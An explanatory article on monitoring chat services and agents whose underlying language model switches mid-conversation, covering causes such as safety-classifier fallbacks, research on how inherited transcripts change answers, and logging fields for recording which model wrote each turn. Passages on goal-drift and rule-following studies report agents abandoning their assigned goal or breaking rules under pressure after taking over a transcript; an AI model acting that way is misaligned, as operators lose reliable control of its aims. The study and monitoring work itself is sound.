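# Monitoring deployed language models that change mid-conversation

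## Why the model behind a conversation changes

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An operator, or an automatic rule the operator set up, can switch models partway through a session, even though the user appears to be dealing with only one. The new model then continues from text the old one produced, and its answers may be better or worse than if it had handled the whole conversation. Whoever is responsible for the quality of the service needs a way to detect this difference.

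### What the new model inherits

A model keeps no memory between one reply and the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, calls the interface stateless by default, which means that every request must include the whole conversation so far. If a user has asked two questions and types a third, the application sends a list of five messages (question, answer, question, answer, question), each labeled "user" or "assistant". The model processes the whole list and produces the next assistant message, which the application adds to the list before sending the next question. Agents work the same way, except that the list also includes tool calls and their results. In a run of fifty steps, the application sends the output of the first step forty-nine times.

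Some newer interfaces store the list of messages on the provider's servers. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, let developers send only the new messages with each request, and OpenAI lets them refer to an earlier response by its ID. The model still works from the whole transcript, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token in the chain (a token is a word or a piece of one) as input again on each call.

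The label "assistant" does not identify which model wrote a message. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. OpenAI's reference pages describe assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", which is false once another model has taken over. In an example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the developer writes the assistant's line in a knock-knock joke, "Who's there?", and the model continues the joke. A model that takes over partway through a long session is in the same position, with much more at stake. In the transcript, the assistant has already settled on a format, interpreted the user's request in a particular way and perhaps made a mistake, and by default nothing marks this as another model's work.

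A *turn* is one reply by the assistant, or one model call in an agent's run. Its *authoring model* is the exact model version that produced it. A *switch*, which many sources call a handoff, is a change of authoring model between two turns of one session. The *prefix model* writes the turns before the switch, and the *suffix model* writes the turns after it.

### What causes a switch

Vendors release new versions every few months and retire old ones. In July 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 the new default on Claude Max, one of its subscription plans (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic's own platforms no longer offer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every request to a retired model fails, so an application that stored an unfinished conversation with Sonnet 4.5 can continue it on those platforms only with another model. Anthropic publishes retirement dates and recommended replacements for developers,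 but its cloud partners set their own retirement schedules. An application's users learn of the upgrade if the developer tells them.

Outages can change the model with less warning. Some applications reach models through a gateway, a service that connects an application to many model providers. Sacra's *AI Routing Is a Trust Product* reports that one gateway, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 models from more than 60 providers through one interface. An application that uses a gateway can try a backup when its first choice does not answer. The developer picks the backup in advance and so knows that a switch can happen, but whether anyone is told when it happens depends on how the developer built the application. Government action can also make a model unavailable. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it with immediate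 effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until July 1. Everyone knew about this change, and anyone in the middle of a project on Fable 5 had to either wait almost three weeks or continue with a different model.

Operators also change models to save money. A router reads each request, estimates how hard it is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model. One mode of the Auto-Router from LiteLLM, a gateway software vendor, makes this estimate only when the user asks something new, then keeps the chosen model for the continuation turns that follow. An agent therefore stays on one model while it works through a request and may switch to another for the next. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, its own test on three Gemini models at different prices, the router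 cut costs by about 58% and still got 82 of 90 exact-match answers right. The operator knows that the router changes models and can choose whether to show users.

Safety filters cause the best-documented switches. Fable 5 is capable enough at hacking and biology that Anthropic checks every request with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content. When a classifier detects such content in the Claude apps, a less capable model usually re-runs the request in the same conversation. This is called a *fallback*, a term also used for the automatic switch to a backup during an outage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the current substitute for biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

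After a switch, the conversation stays on the substitute model until the user changes it back by hand. Changing back can set off the same filter again, because the request that triggered it is still in the history, so one session can contain several switches. The trigger may also be something the user never typed, since the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as messages. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement one tier down, where flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is therefore the suffix model in some sessions and the prefix model in others.

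Developers who call the models directly get different treatment. For them fallback is off by default, and a blocked request comes back as a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a developer has to switch fallback on in each request, and that code paths such as retry buttons, which often build requests of their own, can easily leave it out. Three details in their guide complicate the tidy picture of one session with one switch in it:

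- After a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute model without any new block. Sending later turns to the model that handled an earlier one is known as *sticky routing*.
- If several agents share a session, only the agent that hit the refusal moves. The others stay on Fable 5, and two models are then at work side by side.
- A classifier can fire in the middle of a reply. The interface keeps the half-finished text and the substitute continues from it, which gives a single turn two authors.

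The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the developer can check it. The developer's users can see it only if the application shows it to them. Vendors can also adopt or drop this kind of openness as they choose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had at first limited the model's use for AI research without telling anyone.

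Finally, users change models themselves, by picking another name from a menu or accepting an offer. In its coding tool Codex, OpenAI may offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, while an extra safety check delays a request to certain GPT-5.6 models. The company promises that this control will not silently switch models. The user therefore knows about the change, but Luna still has to continue a transcript that a stronger model wrote.

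### How often it happens

The only rate for whole sessions comes from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic said its classifiers fire in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure predates several changes, some of which made the classifiers fire more often and others less often. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. Anthropic also forecast that Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers would intervene 85% less often than Fable 5's. In September, it said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its classifiers triggered more often than Opus 5's. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic,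 2026) presented the newest version, which still has strong safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity.

We can't calculate the current rate from these figures because they don't include biology's share of all fallbacks before the 85% cut. If biology had caused half of them, and nothing else had changed, the rate would fall from 5% of sessions to about 2.9%. If biology had caused a tenth, it would fall to about 4.6%.

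An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to any particular service. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article that DeepLearning.AI published in June 2026, collected independent tests of Fable 5 with its safeguards on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93% to 56% if refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average over tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of them. These tests predate the August changes and lean toward technical material, but a company that serves chemists should still expect figures closer to these than to 5%.

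No public rates seem to exist for the other causes. A router that chooses a model for each new question could easily produce more switches than all safety filters combined, or hardly any, depending on its settings and traffic, so operators have to count their own switches.

### What monitoring means, and the recommendation

Monitoring a service means measuring it regularly while it runs, so that someone notices when it gets worse. Teams might measure the share of replies that follow the user's formatting instructions, or the share of support requests that the assistant resolves. Interpreting these numbers requires a *baseline*, the value expected when the service is working well. *Drift* is movement away from the baseline, and an *alert* is a message sent when drift passes a limit set in advance. If an assistant normally resolves 80% of requests and the limit is 75%, a week at 73% triggers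 an alert.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Suppose an operator replaces an old model with a better one and quality rises from 80% to 84%. If the new model would have reached 88% in conversations it had written from the start, then something about inheriting the old transcripts lowered its score by four points. Detecting this loss requires a *no-switch baseline*, which is the suffix model's score on the same conversations when it wrote every turn itself, rather than the old model's score.

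That definition comes from *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a March 2026 paper by Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues at NatWest AI Research and University College London. They name upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks as the reasons deployed systems change models mid-conversation. In their experiments, the effect of a single switch on the success rate in one instruction-following test ranged from a drop of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13, depending on the pair of models. Based on these results, they advise operators to record which model wrote each turn and to "directly monitor the first post-switch turn(s)".

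A switch is a discrete change point because it happens between two particular turns. Ordinary drift can develop over weeks, and nobody knows in advance where to look for it. After a switch, the operator knows exactly which reply to examine, provided the log records which model wrote each turn. An operator who records only which model the application asked for will look in the wrong place whenever a fallback model wrote the reply instead.

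Khraishi and colleagues used benchmarks to measure the effect of switches, but did not test whether a monitor on a live service would catch the bad ones. In all their tests, the suffix model wrote only the last turn of the conversation. Their data therefore support watching the first turn after a switch, but cannot show how long the effect lasts or how many turns an operator should watch.

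## How much one switch changes the next answer

Khraishi and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model took over from each of the other eight, for a total of 72 switches. Each also continued its own conversations as a no-switch baseline. The team ran all 81 combinations on 200 randomly chosen conversations from each of two benchmarks. The switch always came just before the assistant's last turn. The team stored each prefix model's turns and reused them, so all nine suffix models continued from identical text.

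### The switch effect, Δ

Call one test conversation an *episode*. For a single episode *e*, the effect of switching from model A to model B is

δ(e) = score of A→B on e − score of B→B on e

and the *switch effect*, Δ(A→B), is the average of δ(e) over all episodes. A negative Δ means that B does worse after A's turns than after its own. Both runs use the same user messages, the same suffix model and the same scoring, so they differ only in who wrote the assistant's earlier turns.

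Subtracting episode by episode matters because some conversations are much harder than others. On Multi-IF, the instruction-following benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 42.9% of conversations after its own turns and in 35.4% after GPT-5-nano's, a net loss of 15 conversations. (The published rates fit 198 scored conversations, not 200.) Each rate is uncertain by about seven points either way, and the two ranges overlap. However, both rates come from the same set of conversations, and those that Haiku passes or fails either way add nothing to the difference, so most of the noise cancels out. If the rates had come from two separate sets, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly ten points, and a drop of 7.6 points could easily be luck.

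Khraishi and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws a new sample from the original episodes, with repeats allowed, averages their δ values, and does this 1,000 times. If the range holding the middle 95% of those averages (after a small statistical correction) excludes zero, the effect is *significant at the 95% level*.

Δ includes the effects of every difference between the two histories. If A answered an early question correctly and B would have got it wrong, the benefit to the last turn counts toward Δ, and so does any effect of A's phrasing or layout. Δ is also a net figure, so a value of zero can mean that the switch changed no outcomes, or that it fixed ten conversations and broke ten others.

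### The two benchmarks

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) is a collection of conversations in which one person asks another a series of questions about a short text. In a conversation about a news story on the 2013 race for governor of Virginia, the questioner asks who the Democratic candidate is, then who "his" opponent is, then what party "he" belongs to. In the last question, "he" refers to Ken Cuccinelli, the Republican, but this is clear only from the previous answer. Khraishi and colleagues cut each conversation to ten questions and scored the tenth answer, so the suffix model received the nine earlier answers along with the original text.

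The CoQA score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model used). If the reference is "Republican" and the model answers "Republican Party", precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can keep following instructions as they accumulate over a three-turn conversation. A program can check each instruction. For example, the first message might ask for a text without commas, the second for capital letters throughout, and the third for a word limit. Khraishi and colleagues counted a conversation as a success only if it satisfied every instruction given by the third turn, so in this example a single comma would be enough to fail. Even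 without a switch, all 14 models that He and colleagues tested did worse with each additional turn.

### Results

Of the 72 switches, 16 had a significant effect on CoQA at the 95% level, and 18 did on Multi-IF. If switching made no difference, about 3.6 of the 72 would look significant by chance. The effect was an improvement for 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF and 9 of the 16 on CoQA.

The table gives Δ in percentage points for five pairs of models, in both directions. A percentage in brackets is the strictest level, 95% or 99%, at which the effect was significant.

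| Switch | CoQA (F1) | Multi-IF (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano → Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.3 | −7.6 (95%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | +1.2 | +9.6 (99%) |
| GPT-5-nano → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | +1.0 | +13.1 (99%) |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +0.2 | −6.1 (99%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-5-mini | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5-nano → DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.5 (99%) | 0.0 |
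| DeepSeek V3.2 → GPT-5-nano | +0.6 | +10.6 (99%) |
| GPT-5-nano → Gemini 3 Flash | −2.1 (99%) | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-5-nano | +4.2 (95%) | +8.6 (95%) |

You can infer little about a switch's effect on one task from the reverse switch or from its effect on the other task. After turns written by GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek scored 4.5 points lower when answering questions about a text, but no lower when following formatting instructions.

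On Multi-IF, 13 of the 16 gains were for two weak models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeded in only 33.3% and 35.9% of conversations on their own. After two turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-nano reached 46.5%, which equals Sonnet's own score and exceeds the 43.4% of GPT-5-mini, the next model up in OpenAI's range. This result favors operators who send the easy end of a conversation to a cheap model.

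On CoQA the effects are smaller and depend mostly on the suffix model. DeepSeek scored lower after each of the other eight models' turns than after its own, while Qwen and Claude Haiku scored higher after all eight. An additive model with one number for each prefix model and one for each suffix model accounts for most of the variation on both benchmarks. Switches among the three GPT-5 models changed CoQA scores very little, and Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models from one family share conventions. That explanation doesn't fit Multi-IF, where GPT-5.2's turns raised GPT-5-nano's score by 10.6 points and GPT-5-mini's by 5.1, so an operator can't assume that switching between one vendor's models has no effect.

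Switch effects are very probably real, although Khraishi and colleagues report no correction for testing 72 switches at once. The usual Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0007, which is too fine for 1,000 bootstrap samples to resolve. A rougher check is to count the effects that are significant at the 99% level. Luck alone would produce about 0.7 per benchmark, but the tables contain six on CoQA and 11 on Multi-IF.

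Individual entries are less reliable because all eight effects for a given suffix model subtract the same baseline run. If DeepSeek happened to do unusually well in that run, all eight switches into it would look like losses. Significant results therefore tend to cluster by suffix model, and the 16 found here are not independent.

The evidence of harm is particularly weak on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about 1.8 significant losses among 72 switches, and the table shows two. The larger loss, from switching GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku, is not significant at the 99% level, but the smaller one, from switching GPT-5-mini to Gemini 3 Flash, is. The evidence that a switch can hurt is stronger on CoQA, which has seven significant losses.

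### Why inherited text changes an answer

Khraishi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. On CoQA, they think the suffix model treats the earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them, even though the original text is still available. If the prefix model had named the wrong man as the Democrat's opponent, a suffix model that relied on that answer would report the wrong man's party. On Multi-IF, they think the suffix model copies the format it inherits. If the transcript already contains two replies in the required format, a weak model can continue the pattern without working it out again from the instructions. It can also copy the format of a reply that breaks a rule.

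They inferred both mechanisms from the scores and tested neither directly. The CoQA score can't distinguish between them, because F1 penalizes extra words. If the reference is "Republican", the answer "He belongs to the Republican Party" scores 0.33 (the scoring ignores "the"). A model that picks up a terse style from its predecessor can therefore gain points without answering correctly more often.

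In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models repeat earlier mistakes. They put wrong answers into the assistant's earlier turns and then asked the same question again. The accuracy of strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 38% on math and 40% on coding. Performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. If a model always solved a problem, they inserted a random whole number between 0 and 100 as the earlier answer, so some of the planted errors were ones the model would not have made itself. Such errors could still mislead the model, and a suffix model faces the same situation when it inherits another model's mistakes.

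*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself fully removed the effect.

The experiments above planted errors on purpose. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead used 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply at each point while the logged assistant turns stayed in the history, so it was in effect continuing another model's conversation. A second model judged that 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) carried over something harmful from an earlier assistant turn, such as a false fact, faulty code or a task the user had already moved on from.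 In one conversation, a user who had received code for one data-visualization method asked for another, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting that applied only to the first.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier assistant turns with irrelevant text of the same length. After this change, none of the 96 replies flagged in the three most common categories still had the problem. This rules out length alone as the cause, although a reply can hardly carry over an error from text that has been removed. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although it had not written any of them.

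Correct text earlier in a conversation also affects the next answer, so errors are only part of the explanation. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 algebra questions after six turns of classifying movie reviews. Every earlier answer was correct, but GPT-4's accuracy still fell by about 9% compared with asking the questions without the earlier turns.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models copy working habits from each other. The researchers had agents complete series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that must fit together, and changed the model between tasks. In one example, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, typed short search queries and bought the wrong item when it continued from its own history. When it continued from the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed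 queries and bought the right one. Both histories recorded the same correct purchases, so the larger model's history gave the small model no better facts to work from.

The copying also works in the other direction. With its own history, the larger model mentioned budgets and verification more often than the small one. After inheriting the small model's history, it mentioned them about as rarely as the small model did. Choi and colleagues caution that these shifts alone don't prove that copied habits caused the changes in performance.

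### Goals and refusals after a switch

CoQA and Multi-IF measure whether an answer is useful. An operator also needs to know whether a model still behaves safely after taking over a conversation, and there is much less evidence on this. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. Agents in the study managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation pushed them to reduce emissions instead. Every newer model tested kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps when it ran alone.

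The researchers then took a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted from the goal, and let each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

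This is a harsh test, because the researchers deliberately chose a transcript that had gone wrong. The new models also inherited the portfolio, and since the drift score depends on how much money is in the wrong stocks, they had to sell what their predecessor bought before their scores could recover. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who approves a model based on tests in which it worked alone.

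Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, studied rule-following in 12 regulated fields. They gave three models the same written role, rules and notes on past decisions, then pressed them to break the rules. Every model had promised full compliance when asked beforehand, but replacing one model with another changed behavior significantly for some pairs and not for others. The notes were not a conversation that any of the models had written, so the experiment measures how the models differ under identical instructions rather than the effect of switching models mid-conversation.

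No published study seems to have measured whether a model refuses harmful requests more or less often after taking over another model's conversation. This gap matters because a model that takes over after a safety filter fires inherits a transcript in which the assistant may already have helped with part of a dangerous request. The evidence on copied answers gives some reason to worry that the new model will keep helping.

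### Would the results hold on a live service?

Khraishi and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the specific pairs in the table are mostly of historical interest. How far the general pattern carries over depends on the settings.

The team set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0. Many live services allow more randomness, so their answers vary more from one run to the next, and an operator needs more conversations to detect an effect of the same size. The team also asked for low reasoning effort and short answers wherever a model offers those settings. Asking every model to be brief may have hidden some of the stylistic differences that cause trouble in practice.

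Low reasoning effort probably made the models more dependent on the conversation they inherited. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that making a model bigger doesn't help. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 models removed the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In He and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini recovered best from missed instructions, but they fixed only about a quarter of them in later turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled in the stock simulation, which is another sign that reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. An operator who runs models at low effort to save money has more reason to worry about switches than one who lets them reason at length.

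Another limit is that the user's messages were fixed in advance, while real users react to what they read. Reddy and colleagues note that in the Virginia conversation, if the answer about the opponent had been "A Republican candidate" instead of a name, nobody would have asked what party he belonged to. In the experiment, that question comes anyway. A real user might also notice a mistake by the prefix model and correct it before the switch, which would reduce the harm, or might build on it for several more turns. The benchmarks don't measure which happens more often.

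Khraishi and colleagues acknowledge that Δ on Multi-IF reflects both how well the prefix model followed the early instructions and how well the suffix model carried on, and they don't give separate figures for the two. When Claude Sonnet raises GPT-5-nano's score by 13 points, some of the gain may come from Sonnet's own turns. The large gains on Multi-IF are therefore weaker evidence about the suffix model's answer than the smaller effects on CoQA, where only the last answer counts.

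Nobody seems to have repeated the full grid on chat models released in 2026, but several groups have studied newer models in agents that take over half-finished work. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) and *AgentBaton* (2026) cover coding agents, and *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares six models on the same recorded tasks.

Choi and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication, also comparing each model with its own no-switch baseline. They tested three pairs drawn from four models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on shopping, travel planning and web search. Models generally did better after taking over from a stronger model and worse after taking over from a weaker one. Some effects were far larger than in the chat experiment. On the shopping task, Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 points when it continued from Qwen3.5-27B's history.

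To check whether the effects arose simply because the stronger model had got more of the earlier tasks right, Choi and colleagues kept only the runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures on every earlier task. The effects shrank but kept the same direction. The correlation between the size of the effect and the gap in ability between the two models was 0.93 across all the switches and 0.91 in the matched runs. These correlations are inflated because both quantities subtract the new model's baseline score, so they would correlate to some extent even if the old model's history made no difference. The same calculation on the tables of Khraishi and colleagues gives about 0.65 for each benchmark. Differences in ability therefore seem to matter in chat too, but they predict the outcome less well than in Choi's agents.

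The difference may be partly due to how much text a model inherits. Choi's agents passed on their complete written reasoning along with every search and purchase, whereas the chat models passed on nine short answers or two formatted replies. Choi and colleagues could not include Claude, GPT and Gemini models because their standard interfaces do not reveal raw reasoning. An operator who runs agents on those models can't learn the size of the effect from either study.

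## Recording which model wrote each turn

Operators whose models and traffic differ from those in the published studies need their own measurements of the switch effect. To get them, they have to log which model wrote each turn, not just which model the application requested.

### A minimal record

The table shows one log row for a turn that a fallback model answered. The right-hand column gives the closest field listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs.

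| Field | Example | Closest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Session, agent and turn | session 4471, main agent, turn 2 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` and `gen_ai.agent.id`; none for the turn number |
| Requested model | `claude-fable-5-2` | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Served model | `claude-opus-4-8` | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Provider and account | Claude API, production account | `gen_ai.provider.name`, for the provider only |
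| Reason for the switch | safety filter, category "cyber" | none |
| Previous authoring model | `claude-fable-5-2` | none |
| Turns since the switch | 1 (the first post-switch turn) | none |
| System prompt and settings | prompt version 31, effort high, thinking on | `gen_ai.prompt.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version`, in part |
| History passed on | all text; one block of reasoning dropped | `gen_ai.input.messages`, which holds the full text |

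The turn number puts the rows in order. Each agent needs its own count because an agent can start *subagents*, helpers that make their own model calls, and a safety fallback changes the model only for the agent that triggered it. If the agents shared a count, a main agent on Fable 5.2 working alongside a subagent on Opus 4.8 would look like one session that keeps changing models.

Comparing the requested model with the served model reveals most fallbacks, but only if both names are exact. OpenTelemetry's example values are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613` for the response. These are the same model, with and without its version date, so a program that compared the two strings would report a false switch. Shortening both names to `gpt-4` would hide a move from one dated version to the next. A lookup table of which version each short name referred to, and when, avoids both errors. The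 served-model field contains only the name the provider reports, so it can't reveal a change the provider doesn't disclose.

An application that handles its own retries can hide a fallback completely. Suppose Fable 5.2 declines a request and the application resends it to Opus 4.8. The new request names Opus 4.8, which also answers it, so the two fields match. The retry code should copy the original choice, Fable 5.2, into the requested-model field.

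The provider field is there because the same model can run on several platforms, and moving a conversation between them can cause errors. On January 23, 2026, applications got errors when they sent encrypted reasoning from one platform to another. While engineers worked on a fix, Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Anthropic's own API.

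The reason for a switch matters because different causes affect different kinds of conversations. A cost router sends easy questions to another model, while a safety filter redirects questions that look dangerous, so a drop in quality after router switches is poor evidence about safety fallbacks. Often the reason is available only to the application. For example, Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to safety refusals. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an error, and the code that picks a backup has to record why. Anthropic notes that users can also change the model, effort level or thinking setting at any point in a Claude chat, so the list of reasons should include user choice.

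With the complete log, an analyst could use earlier rows to work out which model wrote the previous turn and how many turns have passed since the switch. But a busy service may keep only a sample of its rows to save storage. If it keeps each turn independently with a probability of 10%, it will have the turns on both sides of a switch in only 1% of cases. If each row also records which model wrote the previous turn, an analyst can recognize the first turn after a switch even when the row before it is missing.

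The log needs to record settings as well as model names because the same request can have different effects on different models. A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium on Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The difference is larger with Opus 4.8, one of the two models that can take over automatically when Fable 5.2 declines a request. If a request has no thinking setting, Fable 5.2 can reason before it answers but Opus 4.8 can't, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A safety fallback can therefore turn reasoning off on the first turn where a model inherits another model's transcript, and low reasoning effort probably makes models depend more on inherited text. An operator who logged only the model names would attribute any drop in performance entirely to the inherited text. Setting thinking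 to "adaptive" in every request makes reasoning available on both models.

The last field records whether the new model received the whole history. Applications often summarize the early part of a long conversation to save space. Some Claude models also don't accept system messages (instructions from the developer) mid-conversation, so the application has to leave them out of requests to those models. If the developer used one in turn 6 to tell the assistant to stop quoting prices, a model that takes over in turn 9 may never receive that instruction.

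### How much OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry has fields for about half of this record, but its rules are too loose to ensure that switches are recorded. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as published on the main site in April 2026, required the requested model whenever that was available but only recommended the served model. An application could therefore follow the standard and still omit the one field that identifies which model wrote a turn. The specification had the status "Development", which means that it could still change. Every generative AI field on the main site now carries a note that it has moved to a separate repository, so a team should check there for newer fields before inventing its own.

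The standard records each model call as a *span* and recommends naming the span after the operation and the requested model, as in "chat claude-fable-5-2". A dashboard that groups spans by name will count Opus 4.8's fallback replies as Fable 5.2's. The served-model field holds only one name, so it can't describe a reply that one model began and another finished. The provider field "may differ from the actual model provider", because many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. Logging libraries fill in the conversation ID only when they have it, so an application that manages its own history has to add the ID itself.

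A sampling program that decides at the start of each call whether to keep it can't give priority to fallbacks, because the served model isn't known yet. The specification lists the fields that software should supply at that point for sampling, which include the requested model but not the served one. The operator can instead sample after the response arrives, or keep the short record for every turn and sample only the text.

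Anthropic itself now supports the standard. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a beta on October 14 that sends spans from Anthropic's developer libraries and API to an operator's monitoring system. An operator who uses the beta should still check that the spans contain the fields in the table.

### What Anthropic's API returns after a fallback

Anthropic's own response format contains more about a fallback than OpenTelemetry has fields for. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in November 2026, works through a request to Fable 5 that names Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A classifier declines the request on cybersecurity grounds before Fable 5 has written anything, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Three parts of the response record this:

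- The top-level `model` field contains `claude-opus-4-8`, the served model.
- The content begins with a `fallback` block. Its `from` field names Fable 5, its `to` field names Opus 4.8, and its `trigger` field gives the reason, a refusal in the category "cyber".
- A list called `usage.iterations` has one entry for each attempt. Fable 5's entry has the type `message`, with 535 input tokens and no output. Opus 4.8's entry has the type `fallback_message`, with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens.

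The `to` field always holds the model's exact ID, while `from` repeats whatever name the application sent, so the lookup table of model names is useful here too. The top-level token totals cover only Opus 4.8's attempt. This doesn't affect the bill in this example, because Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal that comes before any output. It does charge for biology refusals, so an operator who logs only the top-level totals will underestimate the bill when those occur.

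An operator can't always tell from its own configuration which model wrote a turn. If a request sets `fallbacks` to "default", Anthropic chooses the substitute model according to the refusal category. Anthropic doesn't publish these choices in its list of models, and it can change them.

The three signals don't appear in the same way every time:

| What happened | Model named at the top level | `fallback` block | Models in `usage.iterations` |
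|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any output | fallback model | at the start of the content | both |
| Refusal partway through a streamed reply | requested model, in the opening event | where the fallback model takes over | both |
| Refusal partway through a reply sent whole | fallback model | at the start of the content | both, with output tokens for the declined attempt |
| Sticky turn | fallback model | none | fallback model only |

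Sticky turns are the easiest to miss. After a fallback, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, as long as they also have fallback switched on. No model declines these requests, so the responses have no `fallback` block. A program that counts blocks may find one turn by Opus 4.8 when there were ten. Anthropic calls this "best effort" and warns developers that the API may try the requested model again at any time, so a session can switch back to that model without anyone deciding that it should.

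Streaming sends a reply to the user piece by piece as the model writes it, and the opening event names a model before it is known which one will finish. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway, Opus 4.8 continues from the unfinished text, but the opening event still names Fable 5. The log should record both models, with the final author taken from the block's `to` field or from the list of attempts in the closing event. Without streaming, the API discards Fable 5's unfinished text and Opus 4.8 answers without it, so the reply has only one author. The log should therefore also record whether streaming was on.

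### Counting refusals

Some refusals reach the user without an answer from a fallback model. They arrive with HTTP 200, which normally means success, so a monitor that looks for error codes will miss them. In a batch job, a refused item has the result type "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and replies from the fallback model as separate events and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. The gap can widen when a service is busy, because the API returns the refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit.

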